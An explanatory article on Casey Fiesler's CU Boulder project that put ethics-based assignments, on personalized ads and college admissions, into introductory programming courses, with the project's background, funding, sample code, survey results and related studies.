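# Ethics in introductory programming courses: Casey Fiesler's project at CU Boulder

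## Why put ethics into the first programming course?

In the 2019–2020 academic year, a team at the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder) changed some of the homework in three introductory programming courses. The new exercises taught the same coding skills as the old ones, but through problems that raise an ethical question, such as how a social media platform picks advertisements for its users or how a college might use a computer to rank applicants. Casey Fiesler, a professor of information science, led the project. She has a law degree from Vanderbilt University and a doctorate in human-centered computing from Georgia Tech, and her CU Boulder profile lists her fields as technology ethics and policy, online communities, and computing education.

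Fiesler and five co-authors described the work in *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* (2021), a paper at SIGCSE, a computer science education conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The co-authors were Mikhaila Friske, Natalie Garrett, Felix Muzny, Jessie J. Smith and Jason Zietz. The group included three instructors and two teaching assistants from the courses. The paper is an experience report, in which teachers describe and assess something they tried, without the controls of an experiment.

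### The trouble with a separate course

Computing degrees that teach ethics have mostly done so in a standalone course, often taken near the end of the degree. In the mid-2000s ABET, which accredits engineering and computing programs in the United States, began to require that computer science students learn about ethical and social issues, but it gave no clear guidelines on how. Fiesler and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of a sample of accredited programs, in which the most common approach was a required class in the third or fourth year, taught by either the computing department or another department, such as philosophy. Ethics integration, also called embedded ethics, means teaching ethics inside the technical courses.

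CU Boulder's ethics requirement in 2020 was a loose version of the standalone arrangement. The bachelor's degree in computer science required one three-credit ethics course, which students chose from a list of five, Tan reported in *Ethics In Tech*, an April 2020 article in a student magazine. Two of the five, Information Ethics and Policy and Ethics and Information Technology, were plainly about computing. The other three were Ethics, Philosophy and Society, and Critical Encounters. A student could therefore meet the requirement with general philosophy and never practice applying it to software. Tan wrote that many computer science students struggled to recall any mention of ethics in their technical classes.

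Fiesler and colleagues have three reasons for not relying on a late standalone ethics course. The simplest is that many people who learn to program never major in computing, so a requirement for majors misses them. One of the Boulder courses, with 170 students in fall 2019, mainly served other science and engineering majors and students who had not yet picked a major.

They also object to teaching ethics in a separate course because it does not show students that ethical judgment is part of technical work. "It's very easy to think about ethics as something someone else does," Fiesler told Tan. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) reported in *Embedded EthiCS* that even in Harvard electives that covered ethics and computing together, students who were earnestly committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it once they had a technical design task. They therefore argued for repeated practice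 to make ethical thinking a habit. The same problem could arise when ethics is put into a coding exercise, because beginners have to attend to both the code and the ethical question.

Another argument is that students form their professional values during their training, so after two or three years of computing without any ethics, it may be too late. This argument has the least support. Fiesler and colleagues compare it to the case for teaching programmers to document their code well from the start, but they offer no data on how students' values change over a degree. It also only partly fits Boulder's own requirement. "Ethics" and "Philosophy and Society" both had introductory course numbers, so a computer science student could have taken either one early, and the weakness of those courses was that they were general.

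A more practical argument, with better evidence but less to do with ethics, is that real-world context can raise success rates and retention in introductory computing courses. Earlier research that Fiesler and colleagues cite found this effect, and also found that emphasizing social impact helps attract and retain women and other underrepresented groups. Ethical problems provide real-world context, but so would many problems that raise no ethical questions. Ethics had not been a priority in introductory courses. In a 2006 survey, instructors rated it among the least important topics for a first programming course, and a 2019 analysis of syllabi found no mention of it among the learning outcomes.

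Fiesler told Tan that, ideally, students would have both a required class on technology ethics and ethics in their other classes. Doore, Trim and colleagues (2025) also favor a combination in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing*, and they give an example. A first-year student has a short lesson on checking where a dataset came from while learning to clean the file and analyze it in Python. Later, in a dedicated course, the same student spends a few weeks on how people collect and prepare data, including questions about informed consent, surveillance and who gets to decide the categories.

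### "Not doing computer science"

The idea of integrating ethics into computing courses was more than twenty years old when the Boulder team took it up. In 1994 the US National Science Foundation funded ImpactCS (Impact Computer Science), a project that brought together 25 experts to define what computer science students should learn about ethics and social impact. In the project's second report, *Implementing the Tenth Strand*, Martin, Huff and colleagues (1996) proposed making the subject a required part of the curriculum, a tenth strand beside the established technical areas. They recommended both a separate course and integration, but preferred integration if a department could manage only one. They considered it a weakness of the separate course that only one faculty member had to know the material, though integration would work only if enough of the faculty committed to it. They also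 sketched an assignment much like the later Boulder ones, in which students would write a program to rank candidates for an organ transplant using their own priority scheme, and would have to justify the scheme.

*Communications of the ACM* published the proposal as *Implementing a Tenth Strand in the CS Curriculum* (1996), and a hostile letter to the editor followed. Fiesler and colleagues quote its claim that ethical consideration is "not doing computer science." *From Awareness to Action*, the third report of the ImpactCS project, covers the letter in more detail. The letter writers complained that the proposed material had none of the standard elements of computer science research and education. They cited the organ-transplant exercise, role-playing and debating, and found it hard to imagine a computer scientist teaching such things. They thought ethical and social concerns were for philosophers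 and sociologists. Fiesler and colleagues date the letter to 1996, but ImpactCS places it in the April 1997 issue, which fits better because the article appeared in the last issue of 1996.

ImpactCS had a good reply to the writers' criteria for what counts as computer science, which were so narrow that they would also exclude much of software engineering and human-computer interaction. The transplant exercise was also a poor example to criticize. To rank the candidates, a student has to read in records, compute a score for each and sort a list, which is ordinary beginners' programming.

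It is harder to say who should teach the material. ImpactCS cited Einstein's argument that physicists have a duty to discuss the moral implications of atomic weapons, and held that computing professionals are needed in the same way for the problems that computing brings. This is a reason for computer scientists to think about ethics, but it does not show that they are equipped to teach it. Fiesler and colleagues reply that if instructors pass over ethical issues when they come up in technical work, students may learn that such issues are for someone else to worry about. That seems right, but an instructor with no background in ethics still needs help.

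ImpactCS ended by calling for ethics in most, if not all, computer science courses. Two decades later, this was still not standard practice, though there were some strong examples. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS was among the best known. In that program, a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy works with a computer science professor to find an ethical issue in the course material, teaches it in one or two class sessions and designs an assignment on it. The pilot began in spring 2017 and reached fourteen courses in three semesters, including the introductory Great Ideas in Computer Science, where the topic was electronic privacy. In every course, more than 80% of the students who answered a survey agreed that the sessions were interesting. Grosz and colleagues relied on repetition across the curriculum, rather than any single module, to produce ethically minded designers.

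Fiesler and colleagues consider the Harvard model effective but resource-intensive. They chose the approach that required the least work from instructors, who often have very large classes and little time to develop new material. Ethics experts from outside the courses rewrote existing assignments, and the instructors and teaching assistants then adjusted them. Students therefore got only a small amount of ethics. In the main pilot, each course replaced two of its six or eight assignments, and students might not study ethics again in their next programming course.

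### The grant and the fellows

The money came from the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a grant competition that Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies opened in October 2018. The last three are philanthropies of people who made their fortunes at eBay, Google and craigslist. The funders' reasoning was close to Fiesler's. In Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, Paula Goldman of Omidyar Network argued that students will treat ethics as an afterthought if it is optional. The funders offered up to $3.5 million in two stages. First-stage winners would get up to $150,000 each to develop and pilot ways to integrate ethics into existing undergraduate courses, and second-stage winners would get up to $200,000 each to spread the most promising approaches.

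In April 2019, the funders awarded a total of $2.4 million to 17 first-stage winners. The list in Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science* includes a Georgia Tech project in which students would role-play the effects of a new technology on a community, a plan at Miami Dade College to work with local nonprofits, and Embedded EthiCS. Tan reports that 18 universities won, but Mozilla counts initiatives, one of which had leaders at three institutions.

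Fiesler's CV (2024) lists the Boulder grant under the title "Seeding a Culture of Ethics in Computing." It was worth $117,777, with a supplement of $53,538, and ran from April 22, 2019 to December 31, 2021. The project consisted of the set of assignments for introductory courses and an ethics fellows program, which Mozilla's announcement describes as a way to embed students interested in ethics in advanced technical classes.

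The spring 2020 fellows were students at various levels who were already taking computing classes. CU Boulder's *Responsible Computing Fellows*, the call for applications, invited undergraduates from any department who were enrolled that semester in a computing-related course with a technical component. Applicants wrote a short essay on their interest in the subject. Those selected received $500 and met for an hour a week to connect current events and ethical issues with the content of their computing classes. Fiesler ran the meetings with Natalie Garrett, then a doctoral student, and the fellows also helped develop ideas for ethical material in the introductory courses.

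Fiesler told Tan that the program was based on a theory that students who had spent a semester talking about ethics might raise the issues in their classes. This is an easy way to get ethics into a course because the instructor doesn't have to change anything. But the fellows were volunteers who were already interested in ethics, and their classmates would hear about the issues only if the fellows spoke up. A required assignment at least presents the problem to everyone enrolled.

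### After the first grants

The first group of winners met in November 2022 to share results. Mozilla Foundation credited them with more than 100 classes for more than 15,000 students. That total can only be rough, because the same account lists 20,000 students at Berkeley alone. *Foundation/Mozilla Education*, a more recent Mozilla Foundation overview, gives 26,385 students for the first US group. These figures count the students reached and don't measure what they learned. By the November 2022 meeting, Embedded EthiCS had over 100 modules in more than 40 courses, and Stanford and the University of Toronto were among the institutions that had adopted or studied the model.

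In 2023 Mozilla renamed the competition the Responsible Computing Challenge, to include the humanities, social sciences, design and law. That year's cohorts were made up of eight universities in Kenya, nine in India and 15 projects in the United States. The American projects received $2,225,000, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla announces 15 new Responsible Computing Challenge awardees in the US* (2023). Some of the new projects were similar to Boulder's. Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya, for example, planned to teach ethics within a second-year programming course and have students apply it in a final project, according to Mozilla Foundation's project descriptions. Others had little to do with programming, such as Michigan State University's redesign of a course on technology and development to center African perspectives.

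Eight South African universities joined the Responsible Computing Challenge in 2025, and a third US cohort of nine followed in 2026, with the Mellon Foundation as co-funder. CU Boulder is not in that cohort, though two other Colorado institutions are. Mozilla Foundation now counts 64,211 students across all countries, about nine in ten of them in the United States. The 2026 grants are worth up to $125,000 over two years. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* excludes proposals for a standalone ethics course unless they also integrate ethics into the wider curriculum.

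## What did the students have to program?

### Rewriting an existing exercise

Fiesler and Garrett, the project's ethics specialists, rewrote homework the courses already used. In the example Fiesler gave Tan, a fortune-telling program became one that picks a personalized ad. A beginner would write both in much the same way, by asking the user some questions, testing the answers, and printing text that depends on them.

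The instructors and teaching assistants then adapted the drafts to their courses and wrote the grading criteria. Fiesler and colleagues made a Python and a C++ version of each assignment because the courses used different languages.

Other teachers were rewriting exercises in the same way. *Assignments that Blend Ethics and Technology* (Doore, Fiesler and colleagues, 2020) describes one by Evan Peck, a computer scientist at Bucknell University. Many introductory courses teach lists and loops by having students manage a grade book. Peck kept the lists of grades but told students that the grades belonged to job applicants, and asked for a program to decide whom to accept and whom to ignore. After the students had chosen their criteria, Peck told them the stories behind some of the lists. One applicant had been through a personal trauma during one semester, and another had made a mistake entering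 the data.

The main Boulder pilot covered three courses. In summer 2020 the team also tried a redesigned version of one of them, INFO-B.

| Course | When | Language | Students | Mainly for | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-A | Fall 2019 | Python | 170 | Other science and engineering majors, undeclared students | 2 of 6 assignments |
| CS-B | Spring 2020 | C++ | About 700 | Computer science and engineering majors | 2 of 8 assignments |
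| INFO-A | Fall 2019, spring 2020 | Python | 195, then 214 | Information science, communication and journalism students | 2 of 8 assignments |
| INFO-B | Summer 2020 | Python | 17 | Same as INFO-A | Ethics throughout, in five case studies |

The three large courses used the same two assignments, one on personalized ads and one on college admissions. Each also set aside time to discuss them. In CS-B and INFO-A, a guest speaker gave a 15- to 30-minute lecture after the assignments. CS-A students discussed them in recitations, the smaller class meetings that accompany a large lecture, and also heard a guest lecture on ethics and a lecture on AI bias from their instructor. These lectures and discussions mattered because students could finish either program without thinking about ethics.

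### Personalized ads

The personalized-ads assignment taught conditionals, which make a program do different things in different cases, and booleans, the true-or-false values that conditionals test. Students had to write a program that asks for some information about a social media user and returns the text of a suitable ad. They made up the ads themselves.

The students had to write a series of functions (small, named pieces of a program), each more complicated than the last. The Python code below illustrates what their answers might look like. It does not come from the Boulder courses, and its numbers are invented.

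```python
# Illustration only, not the Boulder team's code

WEALTHY_AREAS = ["94027", "10007"]

def dog_food_ad(owns_dog):
    if owns_dog:
        print("Dog food, 20% off this week")

def phone_case_ad(friends):
    if friends > 300:            # so probably an extrovert
        print("Phone case with a puppy on it")
    else:                        # so probably an introvert
        print("Phone case with a kitten on it")

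def watch_ad(zip_code, age):
    if age < 23:                 # so probably a student
        print("Plastic watch, $15")
    elif zip_code in WEALTHY_AREAS:
        print("Gold watch, $4,000")
    else:
        print("Plastic watch, $15")
```

The dog-food function is a one-way decision that shows the ad if the user owns a dog and otherwise does nothing. It uses a fact about the user rather than a guess.

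The function that counts friends chooses between two outcomes. According to the assignment, research had linked the number of friends a person has on a platform to extroversion, and extroversion to liking dogs. The assignment also said that people are more likely to click on an ad for any product if it reminds them of their pet. The program therefore guesses a user's personality from their number of friends, and which animal they like from that personality, without asking about either.

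There is some evidence for the link. Faunalytics' *Personalities Of Self-Identified “Dog People” And “Cat People”* summarizes an online survey in which self-described dog people scored higher on extraversion than cat people. In *Cat People, Dog People*, Facebook researchers Adamic, Burke and colleagues (2016) looked at about 160,000 Americans who had shared photos of cats or dogs on the site, and found that dog people had 26 more friends on average. But that is a difference between two averages, and many cat owners must have more friends than many dog owners. The if-statement turns the difference into a rule that separates people with 301 friends from people with 299. Adamic and colleagues also found that cat people got invited to more events, so a student who measured extraversion by invitations might well have written the opposite rule.

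The last function is a multi-way decision, with more than two branches. The program has to choose between expensive and inexpensive products, using the platform's data on average incomes by zip code and on how income varies with age. According to the assignment, college students have less money to spend wherever they live. The sketch above therefore tests for age first, and a 20-year-old in a rich neighborhood gets the plastic watch. If the first two branches were swapped, the same person would get the gold one. The order of the branches is a standard lesson about conditionals, but here it also reflects an assumption that young people have less money, which is wrong for a 22-year-old with a well-paid job. The mistake does little harm when the ads are for watches, but it could do the user much more harm if they were for jobs or loans.

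Two well-known cases came up in the discussion afterwards. In one, the retailer Target had used its customers' purchases to estimate which of them were pregnant. As with the friend count, the company could learn something a person had never told it, though pregnancy is far more private than a preference for dogs.

The other case was Cambridge Analytica. Tan explains that a company called GSR exploited a loophole in Facebook to harvest users' data and sold at least some of it to Cambridge Analytica, which used it for political profiling. Fiesler and colleagues designed the friend-count function to lead into this case. In their account, the manipulation lay in using inferred personality traits to decide how to advertise something to someone, not in deciding what to advertise. The phone case is a harmless version of this, since everyone sees an ad for the same product and only the animal changes.

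An outside review suggests that much of the lesson depends on the teacher. Judy Goldsmith and Colleen Greer led an evaluation of the assignment for the Responsible Computer Science Challenge in December 2021. They found that it could replace a similar exercise in a first programming course, but in *Personalized Ads* (2022) they wrote that instructors would have to supply background on interpreting social class, gender and age, and create a rubric for both the technical and the ethical parts. This seems fair, because the zip-code function gives students a reason to sort people by wealth and nothing in the code prompts them to ask whether they should.

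### College admissions

The admissions assignment taught students to read data from a file, go through a list item by item and write the results to another file. Its premise was that colleges with growing numbers of applicants may start using algorithms to choose which applications a person will look at more closely. Students received a file of fictional applicants with four measures for each: grade point average (GPA), score on the SAT (a standardized admissions test), the difficulty of the high school's curriculum, and "demonstrated interest." Some colleges score demonstrated interest by tracking whether applicants open emails, visit the college's website or engage with it on social media.

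The assignment told students how much weight to give each measure. The weights were based on a survey of admissions officers, so the program imitated what admissions officers already did. Peck's students, by contrast, had to choose the criteria for their hiring program and could then see whom their choices had hurt.

Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah later reused the assignment, with credit to the Boulder team, and its instructions show the steps in detail. The numbers may not all match those at Boulder. In BYU's *College Admissions Algorithms*, from 2023, the program first puts the SAT score and the GPA on a scale of 0 to 10, by dividing the one by 160 and multiplying the other by 2. It then calculates

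score = 0.3 × SAT + 0.4 × GPA + 0.2 × high school quality + 0.1 × interest

and lists everyone who scores 6 or more. One of the sample applicants, Adelicia von Krupp, has a GPA of 4 out of 5 but an SAT score of only 900 out of 1600. With 5 for interest and 2 for the high school, von Krupp scores 5.79 and just misses the list.

Students then had to look for people whom the formula might wrongly reject. The instructions suggest that an applicant might have a 0 for interest because they don't use social media or have no computer at home, and that one with high grades and a low SAT score might have had a single bad day. The students wrote a function that flags anyone with an interest score of 0, or with a GPA more than 2 points above their SAT score on the common scale. A flagged applicant needs a score of only 5 to get through. Von Krupp has a converted GPA of 8 and a converted SAT score of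 5.6, so the function flags von Krupp, who makes the new list.

Two more checks use grades from four semesters. One checks for a single grade more than 20 points below all the others, and the other for grades that rose every semester. Either can save an applicant who scores at least 5 from rejection. Neither would have helped von Krupp, whose grades were 88, 92, 83 and then 72. But none of the functions checks for a decline, so von Krupp still gets in because of the low SAT score.

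The corrections can also create new problems. BYU's students write a "slightly improved" version, as the instructions call it, that accepts every flagged applicant regardless of score. Someone with terrible grades and an interest score of 0 would be accepted, while someone with the same grades and an interest score of 1 could be rejected. This would be good to argue about in class, but the instructions don't mention it.

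Without such discussion, the assignment can have little ethical content. BYU still set it in September 2025, but students handed in only their code, which an auto-grader checked by comparing its output files with the correct ones. The 2023 objectives had included understanding "missing information in data, and human judgements in algorithmic decisions." BYU's *College Admissions Algorithms* (2025) replaced that objective with "understanding outliers and data exploration." It kept the questions about the home computer and the bad test day, but students did not have to submit answers.

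At Boulder, the discussion after the assignment covered bias and fairness, how data represent people, the human judgment that goes into an algorithm, and what role algorithms should have in such decisions. A second review for the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, Bemidji State University's *College Admissions Algorithms* (2022), found that the assignment would take very little preparation and suit instructors new to leading discussions of this kind. The reviewers also warned that students would need help to notice the ethical concepts "bubbling just beneath the surface," and saw a particular opportunity in explaining what the outliers have to do with equity.

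### The admissions formula without code

Fiesler later adapted the exercise for a class on computing and society, where most students had little experience with computers. In Fiesler's *College Admissions Algorithms*, students do the arithmetic by hand. They first describe in plain language how the algorithm should work, then choose weights and a cut-off, make up three applicants and calculate what happens to each.

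The example in the instructions gives test scores a weight of 0.2, grades 0.4, the strength of the high school's curriculum 0.3 and demonstrated interest 0.1. Each measure runs from 0 to 10, and an applicant needs a score above 5 to be considered further. The first row of the table below is Fiesler's sample applicant. The other rows are invented and show one applicant with a single number changed each time.

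| Applicant | Tests (0.2) | Grades (0.4) | Curriculum (0.3) | Interest (0.1) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiesler's sample | 5 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 7.4 | Considered |
| Invented applicant | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.6 | Dropped |
| Same, with interest at 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.1 | Considered |
| Same, with curriculum at 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5.2 | Considered |

The invented applicant fails by 0.4 points. If the 0 for interest means that the applicant read about the college and wasn't interested, the formula is working as intended. But the 0 might only mean that the college has no data, perhaps because the applicant used a library computer or asked a teacher about the college instead of visiting its website. The formula can't represent "unknown," so a missing value counts as the worst possible one. A programmer could instead leave interest out when there is no data and divide by the remaining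 weights, which add up to 0.9. The applicant would then score 4.6 / 0.9, or about 5.1, and pass. A student who simply multiplies by whatever is in the file has chosen to count missing data as a 0 without noticing that there was a choice.

The curriculum rating raises a different problem, even if the data is accurate. Fiesler notes in the instructions that this rating often tracks family wealth, since students from richer families are more likely to go to highly rated schools. Its weight of 0.3 makes a large difference. If two applicants both have 5 for tests and 0 for interest, the one from a school rated 10 needs grades above 2.5 to pass, while the one from a school rated 4 needs grades above 7.

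A college has a decent reason to count the curriculum, because it can learn more about a student from high grades in hard courses than from high grades in easy ones. Removing the measure would be unfair to applicants who chose harder courses. But the measure also reflects what the applicant's parents could afford, and the formula can't separate the two. The checks in BYU's version of the coding assignment don't help with this, because none of them involves the school's rating.

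After the calculations, students write 100 to 200 words on the kinds of applicants for whom their algorithm might give undesirable results. They also have to explain how colleges should and shouldn't use such algorithms, given that admissions staff have limited time. This makes the ethical question much harder to skip than in the coding version, but students don't practice coding.

### A course with ethics throughout

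INFO-B was the same course as INFO-A, but the team redesigned it for summer 2020 around five case studies, each on particular ethical concepts in computing. Every case study had a class discussion and a coding assignment or activity, followed by a written reflection. One assignment was about autonomous vehicles. The reflections counted toward the grade, unlike the ethics content in the three large courses. *This Applies to the Real World* (Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler, 2023) describes a later Boulder assignment on content moderation that also included written reflection.

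INFO-B had only 17 students, at most a tenth as many as each of the other courses, so a teacher could read everything they wrote. Its instructor had been a teaching assistant for INFO-A. Fiesler and colleagues think this experience made the redesign go more smoothly, and they advise other instructors to start by replacing a single assignment.

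## How did the students respond, and what can the survey show?

The team surveyed students in CS-B, INFO-A and INFO-B at the end of the spring and summer terms of 2020. CS-A ran only in the fall, so its 170 students were not surveyed. A researcher who was neither an instructor nor a teaching assistant in the courses gave the survey. Students got time in class to fill it in, but no payment or extra credit.

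In the large courses, only 135 of about 700 students in CS-B (19%) and 7 of 214 in INFO-A (3%) answered the survey. In the small summer course, INFO-B, 11 of the 17 students did. Fiesler and colleagues suspect that disruption from COVID-19 partly explains the low response. They report the survey results as percentages only for CS-B, and draw on the other two courses for written comments.

### The ratings

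CS-B students rated how much they had learned from each of the two ethics-based assignments, and how interesting each one was, compared with their other assignments in the course.

| Assignment | Rating | Less | About the same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Learning | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| College admissions | Learning | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| Personalized ads | Interest | 20% | 57% | 23% |
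| College admissions | Interest | 13% | 51% | 36% |

The most common answer was always "about the same." Fiesler and colleagues call the results mixed but with a positive trend, and nearly all of that trend comes from the admissions assignment. Students who said they learned more from it outnumbered those who said they learned less by about three to one, and the ratio for interest was nearly as high. For the ads assignment, the two groups were nearly equal in size.

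The gap has several possible explanations. Reading files and looping through lists may have been newer to the students than if-statements, which would raise the learning score whatever the program was about. That doesn't explain the difference in interest as well. Of the 104 respondents who gave their year, 51 were freshmen, who had probably applied to college recently. In *The Future of AI Can Be Kind*, a dissertation on teaching AI ethics, Register (2024) found signs that students consider an algorithm's mistakes more urgent when they can relate to them personally. A rejected college application may also seem more serious than an ad for a phone case.

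The third question was how interested students would be in more assignments that raise ethical issues in their future programming classes. In CS-B, 51% were somewhat or very interested, 15% were somewhat or very uninterested, and about a third were in between.

### What the students wrote

The survey also included an open question in which students described an ethics concept that had come up in class that semester. They mentioned biased algorithms, personalization and privacy, the subjects of the two assignments, about equally often. Some students wrote about plagiarism, which was unrelated to either assignment. This is understandable, since talk of ethics in a beginner's programming class may well be about the rules against copying code. Fiesler and colleagues suggest that teachers could use plagiarism to introduce broader questions of professional conduct. The plagiarism answers also make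 the 51% a little harder to interpret, because some students may have understood "ethical issues" differently from the researchers.

One student wrote that the admissions assignment had no ethical implications for the programmer, who was just following instructions. Fiesler and colleagues took this as a sign that they needed to explain power, bias and especially responsibility better. The student had a point about this exercise, though, because it supplied the weights.

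A course at San Francisco State University let students make more of the decisions. *Socially Responsible Computing in an Introductory Course* (Gautam, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a Java class of 45 students in spring 2023. In one project, the students had to redesign the university's system for allocating campus housing. They talked to people outside the class, chose the factors that should count, justified them and then wrote the program. One student's main lesson was "how the choices we make as programmers can influence the lives of others," which is nearly the opposite of the Boulder student's answer. The design of the assignments is a plausible reason for the difference, but two comments can't establish that.

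In INFO-B, the team asked students which assignment had most helped them learn a technical concept, which had most helped them learn an ethical or social one, and which was the most interesting. An assignment on autonomous vehicles drew the most engagement. Students wrote that there are often no "right" answers and that ethical audits of AI are important. Some brought up ethics even when asked about technical learning. One had learned to parse data, and also "that code does not have empathy." These are good signs, but they come from 11 students in a class small enough for the teacher to know everyone.

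### Who answered

The 51% who wanted more such assignments were about 69 people, or a tenth of CS-B. The views of the other 565 or so students are unknown, so the true figure for the class could be anywhere from 10%, if none of them wanted more, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much. Even if the 135 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been around 8 percentage points, so it would still be unclear whether a majority of the class wanted more.

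The respondents were not a random sample. Students who liked the assignments, or who had strong feelings either way, may have been more willing to answer, and those who had already dropped the course were probably missing. Fiesler and colleagues report that 40% of the respondents who gave their details were majoring in computer science or computer engineering, and that 43 of the 104 who answered the question on gender were women. They don't give the same figures for the whole class, so readers can't check how well the respondents represent it.

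The gap is worst for INFO-A, which had only seven survey responses, even though one reason for starting ethics in introductory courses was that they reach people who will never major in computing. INFO-A students often came from non-technical majors, and the instructors thought they engaged least with the ethical material.

The comparison between the ads and admissions assignments is more reliable, because mostly the same students rated both. The students who didn't respond might have liked both assignments less, but only an unusual pattern of non-response could explain the whole gap between the ratings.

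### Did students learn less programming?

The students judged their own learning, and the question did not distinguish between programming and ethics. A student who learned nothing new about if-statements but a lot about targeted advertising could fairly have answered "more." The survey also had no comparison group that did the original assignments. Students compared the ads program with their other homework, which taught different skills, rather than with the fortune-telling program it replaced.

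Fiesler and colleagues say they have no reason to think the assignments detracted from technical learning, based on the survey and on what the instructors saw in class. They also mention a student who had taken another coding course before INFO-B and learned more in INFO-B because the ethics-related assignments were more interesting. The researchers' claim is fair as worded, since only about one respondent in ten reported learning less from either assignment. But nobody compared exam results or the quality of the students' code, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also call replacing assignments "an effective strategy," which goes further than this evidence, although they call for more formal research on learning and attitudes.

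*Integration of Social and Ethical AI Topics into a Computational Biomedical Engineering Course* (Clark, Groves and Saucerman, 2026) describes a more direct test at the University of Virginia. In 2024 the instructor spent about a quarter of class time on social and ethical topics and cut the same amount of technical material. Students discussed readings and artworks about AI and wrote short opinion papers and reflections. Clark and colleagues expected technical learning to suffer, but students averaged 95% on problem-solving questions at the end of the course, compared with 87% on the same questions in 2023.

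The 8-point difference doesn't show that ethics improved the students' technical skills, because the two groups took the course in different years and the instructor had taught it one more time by the second. But there was no sign that those skills suffered, even though ethics took a good deal of time from technical material. The Boulder assignments took much less, since students still had to write the same kinds of code. This makes serious harm to technical learning at Boulder less likely, though beginners struggling with their first programs may react differently from biomedical engineering students.

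### Ethics or a realistic problem?

Fiesler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't entirely separate the effect of ethics from that of real-world context. Earlier research had already linked such context to better results in introductory courses, so one would expect some of the positive ratings from any realistic exercise. If the Boulder team had replaced the fortune-teller with a program that calculates bus fares, for example, students might have found that more interesting too, without any ethics in it.

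Creative freedom may also have helped. Writing a funny ad for dog food is enjoyable, though it has little to do with the ethics of advertising, and the instructors noticed that students often put more work into the text of their ads than the assignment required.

An experiment in Register's dissertation suggests that personal relevance has an effect of its own. Participants learned linear regression, a way of fitting a line to data, either with or without their own personal data. They then had to argue against a faulty algorithm for awarding financial aid. Those who had used their own data made more coherent arguments and referred more to how the algorithm worked. If realistic contexts similarly helped Boulder students reason about ethical problems, they would be part of how the ethics teaching worked, and not just a rival explanation for the ratings.

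In *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024), Noelle Brown randomly assigned 85 students to learn K-means clustering, a method for sorting data into groups, through either an ethical story or purely numerical examples. This design can test whether ethical material helps or hinders technical learning. But the story and the ethical issue both appeared only in the first group's material, so even with random assignment, any difference between the groups could come from the story.

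The San Francisco students' comments suggest that the two can matter separately. One of their projects was a program to divide a restaurant's pooled tips fairly. One student preferred it to the housing project because it was easier to relate to. Another felt unmotivated and couldn't see its social impact, even though the problem was realistic, and was mostly interested in getting the code to work. Gautam and colleagues also had trouble with non-response. Survey answers fell from 31 after the first project to 17 and then 10, and they warn against generalizing.

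### Students' attitudes elsewhere

Later studies at other universities also looked at students' attitudes, and some asked the same questions before and after students had studied ethics in a computing course. This improves on the Boulder survey because students don't have to judge afterwards how much they have changed.

At the University of Toronto, Diane Horton and colleagues studied two ethics modules in a second programming course. Students' interest in ethics and technology rose significantly after the modules, and so did their confidence in identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues, according to the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*. The initiative runs Toronto's program, and Horton is one of its leaders, so this team was also evaluating its own teaching.

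*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from a Northeastern University program that puts values analysis modules into computer science courses. The researchers did the study because the popularity of ethics modules had grown faster than the evidence of their benefits.

*Starting with DEI and Ethics* (2026) reports on a first-year computing course that spent 6 of its 18 sessions on ethics and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Over three years, 451 students answered surveys before and after the course. Afterward, they saw these subjects as more important and better understood how the subjects relate to technical work. All of them took the new course, so it is hard to say how much their views would have changed without it. A third of a course is also much more than two homework assignments, so these results are weak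 evidence of what the Boulder exercises could do by themselves.

The best comparison for early courses comes from six California State University campuses. Teachers there added socially responsible computing, which relates programming to its effects on society, to early computer science courses. Over two years, researchers compared terms with the new material to terms without it. *The Benefits of Socially Responsible Computing in Early Computing Courses* (2026) reports that students' sense of belonging in computing rose significantly at the campuses without competitive enrollment policies. The benefit seemed slightly stronger for Hispanic and Latino students, whom the project particularly wanted to keep in the major.

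This supports one of the Boulder team's practical arguments, that emphasizing social impact can help students from underrepresented groups feel at home in computing. But belonging is only a step toward staying in the major, and the researchers describe better retention as an eventual goal. The results also varied, and Boulder's student body differs from those of the California campuses, five of which are designated Hispanic-Serving Institutions, so the findings may not hold at Boulder.

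Horton's group also asked whether students benefit from studying ethics in several courses. They found that more was not necessarily better, and that a modest number of modules spread over a degree might be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence. This is encouraging for programs with little time. It does not quite contradict Grosz and colleagues, who wanted repetition to build a habit of ethical thinking, because students can stay interested and confident without getting better at spotting ethical problems in code.

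### At work and in group projects

Horton and colleagues later followed Toronto students into jobs and research positions. Tran and Fiesler (2024) summarize the results in *It's Not Exactly Meant to Be Realistic*. Students who had taken ethics modules were more sensitive to ethical issues and more likely to report having encountered one at work. Yet fewer than half reported that the training had explicitly helped them when this happened.

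The first finding is encouraging for teachers, although it relies on what the former students noticed and chose to report. The second is not very surprising, because a short module that teaches someone to recognize a privacy problem doesn't give a new employee the authority to fix it. Knowing the principles may not change decisions much either. Register cites an experiment in which developers who used the ACM's code of ethics made the same software decisions as a control group. Reading a code teaches less than working through a problem in class, but the result is still a reason not to treat better attitudes as evidence of better behavior.

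At Boulder, Tran and Fiesler looked at what students did with ethics in more advanced work. In spring 2023 they held hour-long focus groups with 29 students in 11 teams working on group projects for computing courses. Only about a third of the participants had taken a dedicated ethics class. About two thirds were graduate students, many of whom had done their first degree at another university, so the study doesn't test whether the 2020 assignments had a lasting effect. Tran and Fiesler also did not intend the results to be generalizable.

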